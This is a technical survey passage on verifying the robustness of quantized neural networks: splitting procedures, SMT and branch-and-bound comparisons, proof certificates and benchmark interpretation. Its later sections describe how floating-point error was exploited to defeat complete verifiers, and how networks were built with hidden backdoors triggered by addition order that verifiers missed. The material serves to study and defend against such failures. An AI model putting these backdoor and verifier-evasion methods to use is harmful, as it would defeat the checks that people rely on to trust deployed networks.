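In the worst case, the procedure has to isolate every input. For a 784-pixel image with ε = 1, that means up to 3⁷⁸⁴ boxes with one input each, plus almost as many larger boxes that are split along the way. Memory is much less of a problem, because the procedure always continues with the newest box. Each pixel has three values, so it needs at most two cuts, and no box is more than 1,568 cuts away from the first. The stack therefore never holds more than 1,569 boxes. On hard images the procedure runs out of time, while SMT solvers sometimes run out of memory.

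### Extending the bounds to GELU

Lechner and colleagues restrict their method to monotone functions, which excludes GELU and SiLU. Although they do not discuss this, the restriction is unnecessary if the activation is a lookup table, because the verifier can take the smallest and largest entries in the range instead of the entries at its two ends.

Consider a GELU table with an input scale of 1/16 and an output scale of 1/32. For inputs from −32 to 0, which represent −2 to 0, the entries at the two ends are −1 and 0. The function dips in between, and the entry at −12 is −5. A verifier that used only the end entries would miss outputs from −5 to −2 and could declare a vulnerable network robust. Using the smallest and largest entries in the whole interval gives the correct range, −5 to 0.

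An 8-bit table has 32,896 possible input ranges, so a program can store the smallest and largest entry for each in about 66 kilobytes. These stored values would also handle routines that should be monotone but are not, such as an integer exponential with a small jump in the wrong direction. The proof of termination still holds, because a range with a single input has only one entry.

### The claim to be first

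Lechner and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is "the first complete robustness verification procedure for QNNs" that works for activation functions that are not piecewise linear. They say existing complete SMT-based methods support only piecewise-linear functions.

In 2021, Sena and colleagues had already used an SMT solver to verify fixed-point networks with sigmoid and tanh activations. They described their approach as "not restricted to specific choices regarding activation functions". Lechner and colleagues cite this work in a single sentence about SMT-based verification, without mentioning which activations it covers.

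The two claims can be partly reconciled, because Sena and colleagues used sampled tables in their experiments, so their verification was complete only for an approximate network. For fixed-point networks, they also suggest using the network's own quantization function to decide which table entry applies to an input. A table built this way could have an entry for every number the network can represent, which would make the method complete for the deployed network as well. They do not prove this or test it separately.

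Lechner and colleagues prove completeness for every monotone activation, apart from the gap for ties, but they assume that someone supplies an integer version of the function. An SMT solver could use the same integer version as a table and would also be complete. Sena and colleagues had already verified quantized networks with curved activations, so Lechner and colleagues' contributions are an explicit completeness proof and a method that runs on GPUs.

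### The claim that SMT would be inefficient

Lechner and colleagues write that extending SMT methods through more expressive theories "would lead to inefficient verification procedures". They did not test this. According to their appendix, all three networks they trained use the clipped ReLU in every hidden layer.

Lechner and colleagues inferred that SMT verifiers would be inefficient for activation functions that are not piecewise linear. Their own method handled larger ReLU networks than the SMT verifiers could, and they expected a richer theory to be slower still. Later experiments by Guidotti and colleagues support this for formulas over the real numbers, but the inference does not cover lookup tables. The speed of the splitting procedure on a sigmoid network is also unknown, because Lechner and colleagues never ran it on one.

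### Certified accuracy on ReLU networks

For the experiments, Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit networks to have tight interval bounds. During training, a network receives a penalty for every wrong class whose upper bound reaches the lower bound of the right class. The penalty is the size of the overlap. In the first box of the example, B can reach 11 and A can fall to 9, so the penalty would be 2. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the training method treats its slope as 1. The radius grows from 0 to 4 over five million training steps.

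They then ran the procedure on all test images, with a limit of 20 seconds per image. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. At ε = 0, this is ordinary accuracy.

| Method | MNIST, ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT, Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1% | 92% | 0% | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
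| SMT, Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1% | 99% | 53% | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| Training on bounds and splitting | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

On MNIST at ε = 4, certified accuracy is 95.6 percent, compared with 53 percent for the better SMT verifier, but the two figures come from different networks. Lechner and colleagues copied the SMT results from the earlier paper, whose networks had fewer than a hundred hidden neurons, used 6-bit arithmetic and were not trained for tight bounds. Their own MNIST network has five convolutional layers and, judging by the listed layer sizes, at least 54,000 hidden neurons. The earlier results also come from only about a hundred images per radius, which explains how the SMT verifier could certify 99 percent of images at ε = 1 when the network's accuracy was 97.1 percent.

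The running times are also hard to compare. Lechner and colleagues compare their 20-second limit with average SMT times of more than three hours for the 8-bit network of Giacobbe and colleagues, and of 90 and 49 seconds for the 6-bit networks of Henzinger and colleagues. The 90-second average appears to exclude timeouts, since it matches the 7.9 hours that Henzinger and colleagues needed for the 318 images they solved. Excluding timeouts would make the SMT verifier look faster. But a 20-second run on a GPU is not equivalent to running an SMT solver for 20 seconds on an ordinary processor.

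### How much splitting contributed

Lechner and colleagues also ran their verifier without splitting, computing bounds once for the whole box and searching once for an attack. The table shows the share of images left undecided. The paper's caption describes these numbers as the share for which robustness "can be determined", but it also says that lower is better, and the text confirms that they refer to undecided images.

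| | MNIST, ε = 1 | MNIST, ε = 4 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box only | 0.35% | 3.51% | 3.96% | 19.23% |
| With splitting | 0.35% | 3.47% | 3.93% | 18.51% |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so splitting settled no additional images in the first column, four in the second, three in the third and 72 in the last. These 79 images are 3 percent of the 2,705 undecided cases. Lechner and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from training.

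An SMT verifier might therefore do much better on these networks than the published comparison suggests. The verifier of Henzinger and colleagues also starts by computing interval bounds. On a network trained to have tight bounds, it could probably decide robustness for most images without running the solver.

Splitting helped so little because each image has 784 pixels and each cut narrows the range of only one. Cutting 20 pixels once each produces 2²⁰ (about a million) boxes, and in each box 97 percent of the pixels still have their full range. The rule for choosing which pixel to cut may add to the problem. All pixels start with equally wide ranges, so the first choices are arbitrary, and the rule doesn't take into account how strongly a pixel affects the scores.

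Splitting should work better on networks with few inputs, such as controllers that read a handful of sensors. Three 8-bit inputs have only 16.8 million possible combinations, which a GPU could check one by one.

### Failure on CIFAR-10

The training method did not scale to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Lechner and colleagues tried three strengths of weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small:

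| Weight decay | Accuracy | Certified at ε = 1 | Certified at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The only network with acceptable accuracy had no certified robustness at all. Larger networks behaved the same way on all three datasets, including MNIST.

Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to the limited range of low-bit numbers. For many neurons, the computed bounds reach the smallest and largest representable values, even though the actual outputs do not. The activation is flat there, so its gradient is zero and training can no longer tighten the bounds. A real-valued network with ordinary ReLUs does not have this problem at the upper end, because ReLU has no upper limit. A sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends even before quantization, which could make training on bounds even harder, though the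 experiments do not test this.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Most branch-and-bound verifiers for image networks split the ranges of neurons. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes input splits, which divide the set of inputs, from neuron splits, which restrict the pre-activation of a single neuron. Reluplex's case split for a ReLU is a neuron split.

Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, proved that their verifier VeriNet is complete for real-valued ReLU networks. Its bounds are exact once it has split all N neurons, so it needs at most 2ᴺ cases. For sigmoid and tanh they proved only soundness. Splitting a curve produces two shorter curves, so each split tightens the bounds but never makes them exact.

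These verifiers enclose each activation between two straight lines. For the sigmoid between 0 and 4, the lower line connects the ends of the curve and the upper line is tangent to it at x = 2, which leaves an area of 0.56 between them. Cutting the range at 2 and drawing new lines for each half reduces the total area to 0.12. VeriNet instead cuts where the output is halfway between its values at the two ends. In this example, that point is x = 1.05, and the total area is 0.20.

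*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a verifier that chooses the cutting points by minimizing this area. It computes the best points for many possible ranges in advance and stores them in a table, which takes 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 82 seconds for a GELU network. To choose which neuron to cut, GenBaB estimates how much each possible cut would improve the bound on the final scores.

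The GenBaB experiments used CIFAR-10 networks, allowed each pixel to change by one grey level, and set a limit of 300 seconds. They excluded images that simple bounds could already verify and images with known attacks, which left 100 hard cases per network. The table shows how many of these GenBaB proved robust.

| Activation | Layers × neurons per layer | Without splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
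| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 4 × 500 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| GELU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |

Splitting settled 30 of the 72 remaining cases (42 percent) on the smaller sigmoid network, compared with 4 percent in the Fashion-MNIST experiment of Lechner and colleagues at ε = 4. The networks and time limits differ, but the choice of what to split probably explains part of the gap. GenBaB verified only 34 cases on the same sigmoid network when it used a simpler rule for choosing neurons and cut every range in the middle. Changing only the rule for choosing neurons raised this to 57.

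GenBaB also handles multiplication, division and exponentials, so it can verify vision transformers, which contain a softmax. On one small transformer, splitting raised the number of verified images from 1 to 49, out of at most 67. On an MNIST network with nine layers of sigmoid neurons, however, the number stayed at 62 out of 100 with splitting. Shi and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds that were too loose.

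They also found signs of an error in an earlier sigmoid verifier by Wu and co-authors. That verifier reportedly verified 96 of 100 images on the same nine-layer network, but a gradient-based search finds attacks on enough of the images that at most 92 can be robust.

### Rounding in neuron-splitting verifiers

GenBaB does not verify integer code. Shi and colleagues define their networks over the real numbers, and neither their bounds nor their test networks include rounding. According to Alsmann and colleagues, verification tools generally use idealized real numbers, while deployed networks use a finite number of bits.

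The verifier could also bound rounding down between two lines, since ⌊x⌋ always lies between x − 1 and x. A quantized activation has finitely many steps, so the verifier could split a neuron's input range until each piece covered only one step. The output on each piece would then be constant and the bound exact, which is impossible for a smooth sigmoid.

Even so, splitting neurons would not make the method complete. In the example network with ε = 2, one of the cases is u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1. Both scores are 9, so A is not above B. The only solution is x₁ = x₂ = 4.5, which lies inside the box but is not an integer input, so a verifier that splits only neurons could neither rule out this case nor get an attack from it. It would also have to split the input range, as Lechner and colleagues do, or pass the remaining cases to an integer-programming solver like the one Huang and colleagues use for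 piecewise-linear activations.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* includes bounds for sigmoid and tanh, but for a different problem, in which the attacker changes stored weights. Flipping one bit of the 4-bit weight −1 turns it into −5, −3, −2 or 7. A single interval from −5 to 7 would include many weights that the attacker cannot produce, so the verifier divides it into smaller intervals. If the bounds remain inconclusive, the verifier switches to an exact mixed-integer program. The networks compute in floating point, so these bounds would need further work to cover integer rounding.

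## Checking what a verdict establishes

A verifier's answer applies to the formula or program it received. "Robust" holds for the device only if that formula or program matches the device's code and the verifier made no mistake. "Not robust" is easier to confirm because it comes with an input that anyone can run. "Timeout" leaves the question open, but the run may still produce partial results. If a verifier runs one query per wrong class and only one times out, the others can still rule out attacks toward their classes.

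### Comparing the verified network with the deployed one

Alsmann and colleagues define a quantized network together with its number format, rounding mode and overflow mode, so changing any of these gives a different function to verify. The surest way to find a difference between the model and the device is to run both on the same inputs and compare every intermediate integer, because the final labels can match even when the intermediate values differ.

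| Possible difference | How to look for it | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Table entries | Run the device's activation routine on every input | Single entries that are one step apart |
| Rounding of ties | Use sums that fall exactly halfway between two outputs | Errors of one step, only at exact halves |
| Clipping | Use inputs near the ends of the range | Disagreement only at the largest and smallest values |
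| Overflow | Compare the interval bounds of each sum with the register's range | Very large errors, often with the wrong sign |
| Order of summation | Reorder the sum if the register saturates or the device adds in floating point | Results that change with the hardware or batch size |
| Softmax | Compare the device's labels with those from the raw scores | Unequal scores that become ties |

A variant of the example network shows how little it takes to reverse a verdict. It keeps the pre-activations u₁ and u₂ and the table S, but has the scores

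A = 3 · S(u₁) and B = S(u₂) + 15

At the input (5, 3) with ε = 1, A is larger on all nine allowed inputs, so the network is robust. The closest case is (4, 4), where u₁ and u₂ are both 0. Since S(0) is 8, the scores are 24 and 23.

If the device stores 7 for S(0), which could easily happen because 15 · sigmoid(0) is exactly 7.5 and some routines round halves down, the scores at (4, 4) become 21 and 22. The network then outputs B and is no longer robust. (4, 4) is the only one of the 256 possible inputs that the two versions classify differently, so measuring accuracy on a test set would probably miss the difference. Comparing the 16 table entries would find it.

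The conversion of the inputs matters too. In an example by Sena and colleagues, the output

ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

must be at least 2.7. At (0.749, 0.498) it is 2.745 over the real numbers, but they report 2.6867 for a version with six fractional bits, which violates the property. Truncating the inputs to 47/64 and 31/64 gives 2.6875, so the printed value is probably a slip. But rounding the inputs to the nearest values, 48/64 and 32/64, gives 2.75, and the property holds again. Even the threshold needs care, because truncating 2.7 to six fractional bits lowers it to 2.6875, which the truncated network just reaches.

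A quantized softmax can turn a narrow win into a tie. If the scores 24 and 23 have a scale of 1/256, the exact softmax gives 0.50098 and 0.49902. With output steps of 1/256, both round to 128, and the device's tie rule decides the class.

### Replaying a counterexample

Users can check every reported attack by running it on the device's own code. The attack is real if its values are integers inside the allowed box and the device labels it differently from the original input. The network is then vulnerable, even if the verifier has bugs.

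If the device keeps the original label when run on the reported counterexample, the verdict goes back to "unknown". The false attack may come from a δ-satisfiable answer, a sampled table or a mistake in the arithmetic. Comparing the encoding's integers with the device's, layer by layer, reveals the first neuron that differs. Other proofs from the same encoding remain valid if the formula only allowed extra outputs besides the correct one, but are in doubt if it computed a wrong output.

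Replaying a counterexample is less clear-cut in floating point, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Earlier editions of this annual contest accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so two tools could both be counted correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it.

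In 2026 the organizers ran every submitted input in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime and allowed no tolerance on the input. If the output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organizers did not count its answer against tools that had proved the property. An integer network needs no output tolerance because its scores are exact.

### Certificates for bit-vector proofs

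A proof of robustness concerns every input in the box, so nobody can replay it in this way. Instead, the solver can produce a certificate, a list of reasoning steps that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the result is then only as reliable as the checker.

For SAT solvers, a common format is LRAT. The toy classifier from the introduction, which adds 1 to a three-bit number x₂x₁x₀, gives a short example. With radius 1, the robustness query includes these four clauses:

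1. x₂
2. not x₁, or not x₀
3. not x₂, or x₁
4. not x₂, or x₀

The first two clauses hold because the input is 4, 5 or 6, and the others come from the negated property. The certificate's single step derives a contradiction using the hint "1, 3, 4, 2". Clause 1 makes x₂ true, clause 3 then makes x₁ true, clause 4 makes x₀ true, and clause 2 fails. The checker follows the hints without searching.

The SAT solver CaDiCaL writes LRAT directly, so a program can check the certificate while the solver runs, according to *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026). This avoids storing the certificate, which can be very large. A proof about Pythagorean triples took almost 200 terabytes in the related format DRAT.

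An LRAT certificate proves only that the Boolean clauses contradict each other, so the translation from bit-vectors to clauses needs its own proof. In *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019), Ozdemir, Niemetz and colleagues built the SAT solver's proof into the proof of the surrounding SMT solver. By 2026 there were tools with machine-checked guarantees, such as bv_decide, a command in the proof assistant Lean. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) describes how bv_decide checks LRAT certificates with a function proved correct in Lean.

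*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) covers the path from the SMT-LIB file to the LRAT check with a single theorem. AI agents wrote the theory and the code, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked the proofs. The method supports additions, multiplications, shifts and the other bit-vector operations that a quantized network needs. It certified 80 of 81 test queries. The remaining query was satisfiable, so there was no unsatisfiability proof to certify. The queries came from program verification, so they do not show how the method would handle a network with thousands of multiplications.

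The method does not support arrays, so a user who wants a certificate should write the activation table as a chain of comparisons, even if an array would be faster to solve.

Checkers can have bugs too. Philipp found that three established tools accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. One of them, drat-trim, parsed −010 as the octal number for −8. Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 also returned "unsat" for a satisfiable formula because they mishandled SMT-LIB's "let", which can define several names at once. If x is 1 and a single "let" sets x to 2 and y to x, then y should be 1, but these versions could use the new x and set y to 2. Bitwuzla 0.10.0 fixes this. Boolector is no longer maintained, so programs that generate formulas for it should never reuse a name.

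A certificate can also be a correct proof about the wrong problem. The solver Sundance ignored the commands "push" and "pop", which add conditions temporarily, and proved that all the conditions together were contradictory. A robustness script may use these commands to test one wrong class at a time. A solver with this bug would look for a single input that satisfies the conditions for several classes at once, and might answer "unsat" even though each class has an attack of its own. To prevent this, the checker must read the original file itself.

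### Certificates for real numbers and branch and bound

Over the real numbers, solvers can certify linear reasoning with a list of multipliers. For example, multiplying x ≥ 3 and −x ≥ −2 by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible. Philipp extended Z3 to write such certificates, but Z3 does not support the exponential function, so these certificates cannot cover a sigmoid written as a formula. For floating-point numbers, Philipp's method handles addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison with one rounding mode, but not division, which the sigmoid needs.

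*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced certificates for verifiers that split a real-valued network into cases. The certificate is a tree with one branch per case, and each branch ends in a contradiction between linear inequalities. If rounding errors caused a mistake in the verifier's reasoning, the certificate check fails at that point and warns the user. Some certificates may have to be very large, because short ones for every robust network would imply that NP equals co-NP, which is an open question in complexity theory.

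*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the rules that derive bounds from activation functions. For a ReLU, an upper bound of 0 on the input gives an upper bound of 0 on the output. A sigmoid would need its own rules. The verifier Marabou originally checked these certificates with a C++ program whose floating-point precision was in question. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaced it with a version proved correct in the language Imandra.

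Interval bounds are easier to certify because a checker can recompute them. *TorchLean* (2026) does this in Lean and accepts a certificate only if the bounds match. The same idea would work for a quantized network with any activation table. For the original example network at (5, 3), the certificate could list the four boxes that the splitting procedure discarded. The checker would confirm that they cover all nine allowed inputs and recompute their bounds in integer arithmetic. Its result would not depend on the attack search, the splitting rule or the GPU being correct. A hard image could produce millions of boxes, but checking them would take no more work than finding them.

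### How numerical error broke complete verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier for real-valued ReLU networks. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just declares the network robust on it.
2. Use the verifier to find an allowed input on which the right class barely wins.
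3. Add tiny random changes, each at most 0.0000002 per pixel, until the running program chooses a wrong class.

The experiment tested the attack on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five implementations of the same network, for a total of 320 cases. The attack succeeded in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes. These results show that an attacker can systematically find wrong verdicts, but not how often ordinary verdicts are wrong, because the experiment deliberately used images close to the limit of robustness.

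Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary does not guarantee protection against numerical errors, because an attacker who designs the network can enlarge them. They suggest quantization as one solution, since it lets the verifier and the device compute exactly the same numbers.

Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors triggered by the order of additions. In the hardest case, a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number ω and subtracts it again, which gives 512. If ω comes first, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed this backdoor and another triggered by the arithmetic precision. With a simpler backdoor, accuracy on the same GPU software rose from 0.11 to 98.11 percent when the batch size changed from one image to ten.

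Integer sums avoid this problem if the register is wide enough, but a verifier for integer networks can still make numerical errors. GPUs often compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which represent every integer exactly only up to 16,777,216. A sum of 784 products of 8-bit pixels and weights can reach 25.6 million, so interval bounds computed this way could be slightly wrong. Integer-programming verifiers that rely on Gurobi have a similar weakness, because Gurobi uses floating point. Suppose it accepts 0.00001 as 0, and the encoding uses a constant of one million to switch constraints off. A constraint that should be active could then be violated by up to 10. Recomputing the final interval bounds in integer arithmetic would expose errors in them, but a Gurobi proof has no bounds that are as easy to recompute.

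Ordinary programming mistakes also produce false proofs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted attacks that standard searches do not find, so any proof of robustness for one of these cases must be wrong. On two networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for all ten cases when they split neurons. Both used a library that wrongly assumed a particular spacing of the pooling windows, and the library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for all ten cases on one tanh network and for 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to Gurobi but did not find the exact cause. No verifier gave a false proof for the 11 sigmoid cases.

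At the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. The prototype Agate did so 955 times, NeuralSAT 94 times and nnenum 58 times. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such case and 3,164 correct answers. The true number of errors could be higher, because the organizers usually notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid attack. They do not yet require certificates, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a longer-term goal.

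Users can test their verifier on problems with known answers. One benchmark in the competition turns 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into ReLU networks. The logic gates built from the quantized sigmoid S would allow the same test for a curved activation.

### Reading a benchmark

Timeouts can change which network looks more robust. Ladner and colleagues report results from α,β-CROWN for two CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to verify, with 1,000 seconds per image and changes of up to two grey levels:

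| Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible range of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |

The verifier proved more images robust for the standard network, but the wide network could be more robust if most of its images that timed out are robust. The last column adds the timeouts to the proofs to give an upper limit on robust images. Leaving out the timeouts would hide this uncertainty.

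Wrong answers should also be counted separately. In the tests by Manino and colleagues, the eight software verifiers on average gave a right answer for 11 percent of the programs, a wrong answer for 3 percent, and no answer for the rest. About a fifth of the answers they gave were therefore wrong.

The choice of test cases also affects the results. The organizers built a benchmark of 60 cases from six networks like the two above, and chose 18 of the cases from those on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. Such cases make up 30 percent of the benchmark but only 5 percent of the 60,000 candidates. The share of solved cases is therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary images. The competition's scores are also relative, so the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points even if it leaves many cases unsolved.

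A fair comparison of two verifiers uses the same networks, images, radius and time limit, on comparable hardware. The 2022 comparison of splitting and SMT solving could not separate the effects of training and verification. Running both the old and new verifiers on both the old and new networks would separate them. The gain comes from training if the old verifier also proves most images on the new network, and from verification if the new verifier proves many more images on the old network. Another competition benchmark allows part of this comparison, because it uses one ReLU architecture trained in three ways on each of three datasets.
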